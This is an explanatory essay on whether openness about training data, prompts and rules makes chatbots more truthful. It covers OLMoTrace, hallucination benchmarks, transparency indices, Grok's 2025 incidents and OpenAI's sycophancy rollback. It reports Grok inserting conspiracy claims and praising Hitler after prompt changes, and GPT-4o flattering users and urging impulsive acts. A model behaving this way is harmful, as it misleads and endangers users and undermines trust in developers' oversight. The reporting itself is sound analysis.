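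OLMoTrace can also find matches for an answer when no document contains its claims. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a short biography of himself. It falsely wrote that he had co-founded a company called co:here and worked at Anthropic. The documents OLMoTrace displayed were unrelated to him. One was a description of another man that matched the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". The matches covered stock phrases, and the tool could not show where the false claims came from.

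Willison's test is a single case, but it casts doubt on another suggested use of the tool. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* (2025) recommends it for spotting possible hallucinations, on the grounds that they lack word-for-word matches. But the tool matches wording, so it can find no match for a true sentence phrased in a new way and several for a false one made of familiar phrases. VentureBeat went further, telling readers that the links let them see "exactly where and how the model learned the information it's using". Readers who believe that may trust an answer more because of documents that neither caused nor support it.

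### A false date and its repair

The best example of a search that led to a correction concerns a small falsehood about Olmo 2's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The 13-billion-weight version gave its cutoff as August 2023. The model card for the 32-billion-weight version, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0325 32B*, lists December 2023, and both versions have the same pretraining text.

Ai2 traced the false date to the post-training data, according to HKUST Library. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reports that the error came from examples in the fine-tuning data, the sample answers that teach a model how to respond. For the larger version, the developers removed examples that mentioned a date cutoff. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) explains that these mentions came from the generation of synthetic data, which is text written by a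 language model. Olmo had therefore probably learned to repeat a date that did not refer to Olmo. Jiacheng Liu told VentureBeat that the team had learned through OLMoTrace that some of its post-training data "was not good".

This is good evidence that tracing an answer to its training data can help a developer find and remove the source of an error. It is weaker evidence for the accuracy claim, because Ai2 did not need to publish anything to trace and fix the error. Ai2 announced the repair on 13 March 2025, about a month before it released OLMoTrace to the public, and Liu told VentureBeat that developers of proprietary models could run the same tool privately on their own data. Ai2 also gave no figures in its announcement for how often the model stated the wrong date before or after the repair.

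Ai2 released the corrected datasets under new names, so anyone can compare them with the old ones. In another case, outsiders found the fault. Spiesberger and colleagues discovered copies of a logic-puzzle test in Olmo 3's post-training data, and Ai2 then dealt with them. Advocates of openness hope for this kind of outside correction, but here it fixed an inflated test score rather than a false answer.

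Outsiders can also make corrections without waiting for Ai2. Zingg and colleagues note that anyone who has a model's weights can use editing methods to correct a fact within minutes. But this corrects only their own copy, and there is no established way to pass the correction on to other copies. Removing something the model has learned is harder. Ai2 describes a study in which Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach used an early Olmo model and its pretraining text to examine why. One factor they considered was how often a fact appears in that text, which they could count only because the text was public.

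### What outside researchers learned from the data

The false cutoff belongs to a wider problem. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and four colleagues tested whether models know about the world up to the date their developers claim. They collected successive versions of the same documents and measured how well a model predicted each one. Their measure, perplexity, is low when the text is what the model expects. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it:

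perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If perplexity starts to rise for document versions from after June, the model's effective cutoff for those documents is about June, even if its developer claims December. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) reports that the effective cutoff was often much older than the claimed one. A user who relies on the claimed date may therefore accept an outdated answer as current.

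Cheng and colleagues designed the measurement to work without access to the training data, but they needed Olmo's data to find out why the dates differed and to check their method. A recent crawl of the web includes many old pages, and software that removes near-duplicates may keep an old version of a page and discard the new one. With Olmo, they could look up which versions remained. Marone told Ai2 that they had applied the same methods to closed models but could not verify those findings this way.

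In a second study, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) investigated where a model's statements of confidence come from. They gave 4,817 factual questions to Olmo models and to a Llama model whose post-training data were public. After each answer, they asked the model for the probability that the answer was correct. They then searched the training data for ten examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply.

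To compare the two sets, they used gradients. A gradient describes how training on a piece of text would change a model's internal numbers. If g is the gradient for a training example and h is the gradient for the conversation in which the model stated its confidence, the influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

influence = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The score is high when both texts would push the model in the same direction. Xia and colleagues compared every example in one set with every example in the other, which gave 100 comparisons per question. The examples about the subject scored higher than those about confidence in about 44% of comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, and in about 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that a model may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

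The finding for the larger model is tentative. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such scores sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining a model without a given example. When they averaged influence instead of counting wins, the larger model appeared to rely more on examples about the subject. Still, the study's question matters for calibrated trust, since a user may reasonably ask a chatbot how sure it is. Researchers can detect overconfidence by testing a model, but they need its training data to search for the source.

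Ai2's *Studying how models learn* describes experiments in which researchers took Olmo checkpoints from early, middle and late in pretraining and inserted new facts into the training text. The model's confidence in a fact jumped when the fact appeared, then faded as training continued on other text. Exact repetition made the model memorise a fact quickly but also forget it faster, while paraphrases slowed the forgetting. The theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts errors on facts missing from the training text. These experiments suggest that a model may also forget facts that appeared earlier in training.

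In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) sort research questions by the access they require. A closed model is enough to show that a model can make a certain error. In principle, it is also enough to measure how well a model performs, but companies change their models and withdraw old versions. When researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers, scores changed by as much as 60% between a model's March and June 2023 versions. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can repeat a test on exactly the same model. Research into a model's inner mechanisms always requires the weights, and sometimes also the data or training code.

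On this account, outsiders can measure how often an open-weight model gives false answers without seeing its training data. The data help them explain those answers and check whether a good score reflects knowledge or test questions that leaked into the data.

### Why users still rely on the developer's word

Every study that uses Olmo's training text assumes that Olmo learned from it, an assumption that outsiders cannot fully confirm. Zingg and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing fully open models with open-source software, which many people take as the template for openness in AI.

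Programmers write source code for people to read and edit. A computer then turns it into a program, predictably and with little computation. With a method called reproducible builds, a sceptical user can repeat this step and compare the result with the official program bit by bit. If they match, the published code produced the program. Reviewers can also connect particular lines of code with what the program does, which is why supporters of open source say that enough independent reviewers will find any bug. Even for software, this works imperfectly, and some bugs have gone unnoticed for years.

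A language model lacks both advantages. Retraining does not reproduce the same weights, so they can't be checked bit by bit, and it is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that training Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. There is also too much training text to inspect closely. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 37,000 years to finish Olmo 3's pretraining text. Software can search the text for a known phrase or a test question, but Zingg and colleagues say no tool can examine it deeply enough to find every hidden problem or predict how the model will behave.

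Their comparison comes down to what users must take on trust and what they can check.

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken on trust | How the company built the model, and that it serves the model it advertises | That the published data and code produced the published weights | In principle little, if many people review the code and can rebuild the program |
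| Open to checking | The model's answers and test results | The answers, weights, data and code, and parts of the training by repeating them | The code, and whether it produces the program |

Zingg and colleagues write mainly about security, where a developer may have reasons to deceive. Ai2 has no obvious reason to publish the wrong data, and its logs and checkpoints would make deception more work. The studies above also offer some indirect reassurance, because a model that best predicts the document versions that remain in the published text probably did learn from that text.

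This kind of check can show that a model learned from the published data, but not that it learned from nothing else. Researchers who find a test question in Olmo's data have good reason to distrust the score, while finding none makes the score more credible only if they assume Ai2 published everything.

Another gap remains even if the developer is honest, because fully open models often learn from text that less open models wrote. The developer can publish this text but usually not the training data of the model that wrote it. Zingg and colleagues note that a model can inherit traits from the one whose output it learns from. Olmo's false cutoff, which also came from synthetic data, may be a harmless example.

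### Ways to verify training

Researchers have proposed several ways to prove that a model's weights came from particular data. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps a record of the training that others can check, but Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile. Zero-knowledge proofs use cryptography to show, without revealing the data, that training followed the stated procedure, but they are too expensive for developers. In theory, verifiable training lets an outside party check a training run efficiently. It has worked for models with about a billion weights, but the checker needs a lot of computing power, and the method is not yet practical for the largest models.

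Attested training requires users to trust a chip maker instead of the developer. The training code runs inside a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. At the start, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The code then adds fingerprints of the data it uses and the weights it produces, and together these form a signed report. A user can compute the same fingerprints from the published code, data and weights, and compare them with the report. If the developer had altered the code or the data, the fingerprints would not match.

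So far, researchers have made this work only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because the protected hardware was too limited. Graphics processors, which developers use to train large models, have begun to offer similar protection, so the limit may soon disappear. Users would still have to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips.

A closed developer could instead let a government or an independent auditor inspect its data in private. The inspector would have the same difficulty linking the data to the weights, and the public would have to trust the inspector. Attested training could let the public check for itself, but only if the developer publishes the data, code and weights, because computing a file's fingerprint requires having the file.

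## Openness scores compared with error rates

Galactica and Olmo are single cases, so it helps to look across the industry. If openness makes chatbots more accurate, the developers that disclose most might also have the models that give the fewest false answers. Two indices score openness, and a large factual test measures how often models answer wrongly. Comparing them gives little support to that idea, since several of the models with the lowest error rates are closed. The comparison is weak, though, because it includes few of the most open models and the developers differ in many ways besides openness.

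### An index of 100 disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models. These are large models that people can adapt to many uses, so the index covers the makers of chatbots and also Midjourney, which makes an image generator. For the third edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) drew up 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a disclosure that would satisfy it. A company's score is the number it satisfies. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model. For instance, to satisfy one of them, a company that trains on licensed data must name its five main sources. The rest concern the model itself, including its test results, and what happens after release, such as the rules for users.

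In the index's 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, the team scored 13 companies. Seven reported on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies share no information about their training data or the risks of their models.

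The average fell partly because the team rewrote the indicators and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, which sells AI mainly to businesses, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This indicator of test contamination is one of the most relevant for judging a model's accuracy. Many of the other indicators have no obvious connection with truthfulness. Nine, for example, cover computing power, including energy use and environmental effects. A company could therefore raise its score considerably without revealing more about why its models make mistakes.

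A model can also score highly without being fully open. The European Open Source AI Index's *Granite* describes the training data of IBM's Granite 4.0 as a mix of available and internal datasets. IBM can earn points for describing this data even though outsiders cannot search it the way they can search Olmo's.

### An index of 18 points

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a second measure, the Openness Index, in December 2025. The index scores individual models on six components, each worth up to three points.

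| Component | No points | Three points |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Closed, with no way for other programs to use it | Public weights |
| Licence for the weights | No commercial use | Commercial use without meaningful limits |
| Access to the training data | Little or no disclosure | All the data |
| Licence for the data | No commercial use | Commercial use without meaningful limits |
| Description of the methods | Little or no disclosure | Full technical details |
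| Training code | None | Code or a guide for the whole process, with commercial use allowed |

According to its *Openness Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis scores pretraining and post-training data separately and averages the two. It then adds up the components and converts the total, at most 18, to a scale of 0 to 100. Olmo 3.1 Think gets full marks on everything except the data licence, which earns one point instead of three because it requires users to credit the source. The total is 16 out of 18, or 89 on the final scale.

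In the latest ranking from Artificial Analysis, 14 models share the top score of 89, including several versions of Olmo and Apertus. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL follows with 83. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and o3 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast are at the bottom with 6, which is one point out of 18.

This index is also an imperfect measure of the openness that matters for truthfulness. A large part of the score depends on licences, which set out what other developers may do with a model. A developer gets no points for publishing test results, a system prompt or the sources behind an answer. Artificial Analysis does not present a high score as the right goal for every model, and acknowledges that a developer may have competitive, safety or legal reasons to withhold something.

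### How AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program that used GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Probably only an expert would know the answers to the remaining questions. One is about the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place.

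The model has no web search or other tools. It is told to give only the answer or to make clear that it does not know, and that admitting this is better than answering wrongly. A second model then grades the response. The right answer to the coal coke question is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

If N is the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones, the three main figures are:

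- Accuracy = c / N
- Hallucination rate = i / (N − c)
- Net index = 100 · (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It is easy to misread as the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. That share is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

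Suppose a model has an accuracy of 61.6% and a hallucination rate of 49.8%. It failed to give the right answer to 38.4% of the questions, and 49.8% of those failures were wrong answers. The model therefore answered about 19% of all questions wrongly (0.384 × 0.498 ≈ 0.19), far fewer than the hallucination rate might suggest. On the remaining 19%, it abstained or gave a partial answer. Its net index is 61.6 − 19.1, or about 42.

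The net index subtracts one point for a wrong answer and none for abstaining, so it avoids the usual reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticised. But the instructions do not state the size of the penalty, so two models with equal knowledge may score differently because one answers only at a higher level of confidence.

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. It says it dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. It warns against comparing scores directly across the two versions.

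It also removed the 600 first-version questions it had published. Jackson and colleagues had kept the other 90% private because developers could train on published questions and inflate their models' scores. This secrecy makes the test more useful and partly compensates for what companies do not disclose about overlap between their training data and tests. Version 1.1 has a new public set. At launch, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. If a later model does much better on the public questions, outsiders will have reason to suspect that its developer trained on them.

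### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, at 1%. A model this small, with about one billion weights, can't store many expert facts, but it can score well on this measure by almost always declining to answer.

A tiny model that got 120 of the 6,000 questions right and 60 wrong, and abstained on the other 5,820, would have a hallucination rate of 60 / 5,880, or about 1%. Yet it would answer only 2% of the questions correctly, and a third of its answers would be wrong. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net index of zero. In November 2025 that index would have ranked it fourth, because only three of the 36 real models scored above zero.

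The measure can also make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. On the first version of the test, Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model from 2026, had an accuracy of 67% and a net index of 43, so it got about 24% wrong. Fable's hallucination rate was about 73%, even though it gave almost the same number of wrong answers as Haiku.

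Fable's hallucination rate is so much higher because the calculation leaves out the questions it answered correctly, and it answered four times as many correctly as Haiku did. The remaining questions are probably the hardest. The share of all questions answered wrongly is a better guide than the hallucination rate to how often a chatbot will state a falsehood. But it does not estimate errors in everyday use, since most people ask easier questions and many chatbots can search the web.

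### Open and closed models side by side

The figures below for Gemini 4 and Claude come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Those for Grok come from Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 *AA-Omniscience* rankings, which used the first version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Nemotron's hallucination rate in June, also using the first version. Nemotron's accuracy comes from Doubleword's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B*, which credits Artificial Analysis. An asterisk marks a figure calculated with the formulas above, and a dash marks a missing figure.

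| Model and developer | Openness Index | Developer's transparency score, 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of all questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (Ai2) | 89 | Not scored | — | — | — |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 83 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not scored | 22% | 29% | 23%* |
| Granite 4.1 8B (IBM) | — | 95 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | — | Middle group, average 36 | 49% at most* | 4% | 2–4%* |
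| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | — | Middle group, average 36 | 59%* | 11% | 5%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | — | Middle group, average 36 | 68% | 69%* | 22%* |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 6 for Grok 4.1 Fast | 14 | 32% at most* | 17% | 12–17%* |

Google's two closed models have the lowest hallucination rates in the table. Gemini 4 Carbon also has the highest net index of any model on version 1.1, at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives four to five times as many wrong answers. Both models are closed, and both developers are in the middle group on the transparency index, so openness does not explain the difference.

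Nemotron 3 Ultra comes from a family whose developer releases weights, methods and much of the training data. Artificial Analysis judged its hallucination rate good, which reflects how often the model declines to answer. But it answered only 22% of the questions correctly and got about as many wrong. If openness reliably produced accurate answers, one would expect a better result.

Grok fits the accuracy claim least well. In spring 2026, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed, although xAI had just received one of the lowest scores in the transparency index's history. Grok achieved that rate largely by abstaining. It was not in the top three on the net index, where the third-best score was 20, so its own score was at most 20. With a hallucination rate of 17%, this means that Grok answered at most about 32% of the questions correctly, compared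 with 57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The test also covers expert knowledge, so it provides little evidence about how Grok handles contested political subjects.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee reliability either. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b but disclosed little else about it, and Jackson and colleagues found that it hallucinated more than Claude 4.5 Haiku, a closed model with similar accuracy.

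The two most important rows have no error rates: Olmo, the best example of a fully open model, and IBM, which has the highest transparency score. None of the 14 models that share the top Openness Index score of 89 has a current result on the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking, which includes AA-Omniscience. Olmo's PopQA scores count only correct answers, so they don't supply the missing error rate. The available figures can show that closed models sometimes have low error rates, but not how the most open models compare.

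### Size, money and customers

A large model can store more facts than a small one, so differences in size could easily hide an effect of openness. Jackson and colleagues compared open-weight models and found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 did better on the net index than other models of similar or larger size. Developers can evidently teach a small model to abstain, even if they can't fit many more facts into it.

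The models in the table vary greatly in size. Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.1 8B* lists 8 billion weights, Olmo 3.1 has 32 billion, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion. Jackson and colleagues left closed models out of their comparison by size. Closed developers seldom publish the number of weights, so readers lack the figures to compare open and closed models of equal size. This is a small example of the evidence claim, since the developers' secrecy makes it harder to tell whether secrecy affects error rates.

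Money causes a similar problem, since Google can spend far more than Ai2. NVIDIA is a useful exception because it is both rich and fairly open, but one company is not enough to separate the effects of money and openness. Artificial Analysis discloses in *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) that it partnered with NVIDIA to evaluate the model before release. Readers of a comparison should know about this partnership, though it is not evidence of bias.

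If open companies turned out to have more truthful models, their customers' demands might be the reason. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing power and other inputs. Business customers may demand both documentation and reliable answers, and a company that met both demands would be open and accurate without either quality causing the other.

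The scores also partly reflect how much effort a company put into taking part. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the index team on them.

### Matching the dates

The openness scores are older than most of the error rates. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models the scores are based on, including Grok 3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Companies may have disclosed more or less about their later models.

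The first AA-Omniscience results, published in November 2025, allow a fairer comparison because they cover models from about the same period. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more, and its Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of about 49%, against 81% for GPT-5, which fits the accuracy claim. Google scored well above xAI on transparency, but its Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 88%, against 64% for xAI's Grok 4, which is evidence against the claim.

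Accuracy did not follow openness either. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy in that first round, at 39%, and Claude 4.1 Opus had 36%. Four companies are also far too few for a firm conclusion. Even a perfect match between their openness and hallucination rankings would occur by chance once in 24 times, because four companies can be ranked in 24 orders. Adding more models from the same companies would help less than it seems, because models from one developer share data and methods.

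### Changes within one company

Following one developer over time avoids some of these problems, because money and customers vary less within one company than between companies. In the most striking example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. About a year later, the two Gemini 4 models had rates of 4% and 11%.

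Google's models took different versions of the test, but the new questions probably explain little of the fall in their hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 took both versions, and its rate was about 73% on the first and 69% on the second. Gemini also didn't improve only by abstaining more, since Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly on the first version and Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly on the second. Wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to 5%.

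Grok's hallucination rate also fell. The Decoder reported a drop from 64% for Grok 4 to 22% for the first version of Grok 4.20, and the rate then fell to 17%. All three figures come from the first version of the test. In this case, accuracy also dropped, from 39% to 32% or less, which more frequent abstaining may have caused.

Google and xAI achieved these reductions without publishing their weights or training data, so a company can make its models much less likely to state falsehoods while remaining largely closed. This refutes the strongest form of the accuracy claim, that openness about training is necessary for improvement, though disclosure might have helped further.

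Published test results, another kind of openness, may have contributed. Artificial Analysis began publishing hallucination rates in November 2025 and later included them in its Intelligence Index, where non-hallucination now counts for 5% of the total and accuracy for 10%. This gives companies competing for a high ranking a reason to teach their models to abstain, and the tester can apply this pressure without their training data. The timing fits but doesn't prove the cause, since both companies may have had their own reasons to reduce false answers. Any effect was also not the same everywhere. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 57% and net index of 20 implied a hallucination rate of about 86%, slightly higher than GPT-5's in the first round of testing.

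## Grok's published prompts, OpenAI's Model Spec and visible reasoning

The openness indices mostly concern weights, data and methods. Companies can also publish things that ordinary readers can follow, such as the instructions a chatbot runs on, the behaviour its developer trains it towards, and the reasoning it writes out before it answers. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and many open-weight models display their reasoning. These disclosures bear mainly on the evidence claim, because they seem to show outsiders why a chatbot gave an answer. Grok and ChatGPT also test the accuracy claim, since both went badly wrong after their makers had published such documents.

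### Grok and the South Africa replies

xAI promotes Grok as a chatbot that seeks the truth. Grok answers questions in public on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. On 14 May 2025 it began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, to answers on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, who plays for the Baltimore Orioles. Grok supplied them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers.

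Nolan and Smith (2025) report in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* that when Fortune asked Grok for an explanation, the chatbot cited an instruction from its creators that conflicted with its core design. This was weak evidence, because chatbots can hallucinate about their own instructions. xAI then confirmed part of Grok's account, saying that someone had modified its prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not name the person or release the wording, so outsiders could not tell how closely Grok's account matched the real instruction.

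IT-Online reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, where the public could review and comment on every change. The company also promised new checks on employees who edit the prompt. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* adds that xAI hoped publication would build trust in Grok as a truth-seeking system. Anthropic had already published prompts for Claude, although Neowin called xAI the first leading AI company to take this step.

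Readers can learn little about past failures from a current prompt. At about the same time, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, attributing the figure to "mainstream" sources and suggesting it might have been manipulated for political reasons. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the unauthorised change caused this reply. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Anyone could now read the instructions xAI had posted, but only xAI could establish which instructions Grok was following when it wrote a particular answer.

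### The posts of July 2025

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". This time, journalists could examine a published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed it over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Without publication, journalists would have had only the posts and whatever explanation Grok gave when asked.

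xAI blamed something else. In a statement that The Post Millennial quotes, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back a set of "deprecated instructions", meaning old ones it had stopped using. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, and another concerned matching tone and context. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, on xAI's account, the old code also made Grok susceptible to extremist views in other users' posts. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI said that the fault lay upstream of the bot and was independent of the underlying language model, as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports.

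The timing fits xAI's explanation, but it would also fit if the public change a few days earlier had contributed. The two instructions are similar, and Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it collects probably played a part too. If xAI brought the old instructions back by accident, the prompt it published on GitHub presumably did not show them. That file also could not have shown which X posts the system was adding to Grok's input, so readers who relied on it would have had an incomplete picture of what Grok was given.

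Reading a prompt is also not enough to know its effect. No instruction that xAI disclosed mentions Hitler, and the same words might do no harm in another model. An outsider with access to the same version of Grok could measure the effect of the sentence about political incorrectness by sending Grok several hundred posts with the published prompt, sending them again with that sentence deleted, and comparing the replies. The outsider would need the old code to measure its effect.

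Users noticed the fault in Grok's public posts. xAI said at the time that "the millions of users on X" helped it identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The published prompt helped outsiders discuss the cause, but there is no sign that it prevented the failure or led xAI to the old code.

xAI, which shared the lowest score in the 2025 transparency index, has since cut Grok's hallucination rate on expert questions, but that test offers little evidence about political claims like these.

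### What OpenAI's Model Spec requires

"Truth-seeking" is a slogan, and xAI and its critics can disagree about which answers live up to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes the company's aims in much more detail, giving rules for its models with examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. Each rule has one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root or system rule, but a customer or user can override the lower ones.

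The Model Spec's rule "Do not lie" forbids the model from intentionally making untrue statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. In Evans and colleagues' terms, this is more a standard of honesty than of truthfulness. According to other passages, the model should avoid factual errors and express uncertainty. The Spec also rules out white lies. If a user confesses to cheating on his girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive him, the model may not say it is sure that she will.

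A neighbouring rule forbids sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them to please them. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge a user's opinion but should not change its position merely to agree. When someone asks for a critique, it should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than just give praise.

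The honesty rule sits at user level, so an explicit instruction can override it. In one example, a company runs a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this from its users. Under the Spec, Fred may reply that it isn't sure what model it runs on, although OpenAI notes that misleading people this way may breach its separate usage policies. The Spec also ranks revealing confidential information as the worst of five outcomes, worse than lying. A model may therefore lie to protect an instruction explicitly marked as secret, but not one it only assumes is secret. Asking a chatbot what its instructions are is therefore a poor substitute for publishing them.

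For its own products, OpenAI makes a firmer promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). An instruction like the one behind Grok's South Africa replies would break this promise. But users may not know about the system messages their chatbot receives, as OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec, so they have to take its word that it keeps the promise.

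### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec already had a public rule against sycophancy when OpenAI broke it. The Decoder had reported the rule's "sounding board" wording before the release of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

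OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In post-training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using reward signals, including whether a response is correct, is helpful and follows the Model Spec. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

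OpenAI did not give a formula, but a weighted sum shows how the problem can arise. Suppose there are two signals, r₁ for overall quality and r₂ for users' approval, with weights w₁ and w₂:

reward = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂

An honest criticism scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the criticism totals 0.84 and the flattery 0.54. If both weights are 0.5, the criticism totals 0.60 and the flattery 0.70. The change in weights makes training favour flattery, even though nobody has changed the ratings or decided that the model should flatter.

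OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the fault. Its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the other results were favourable, a decision it later called wrong. Its launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI did have tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a release.

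By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a launch, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance, and admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

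### Whether the public standard helped

OpenAI argues that publishing its models' intended behavior helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The April episode partly supports this. Because the rule was in the Spec, OpenAI could not easily present the flattery as a new personality that some users disliked. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, referred to the Spec's principles of honesty and transparency, and its longer second statement acknowledged that the Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Willison (2025), who had found the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

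The Spec's rule contributed less to the correction. Users could recognise extravagant praise without reading it, and OpenAI restored the old model after monitoring early use and feedback. Outsiders could not have found the cause, because the reward signals were private. The rule had also failed to prevent the fault because OpenAI did not test before launch whether a new model obeyed it, and a published rule needs such a test if it is to improve answers.

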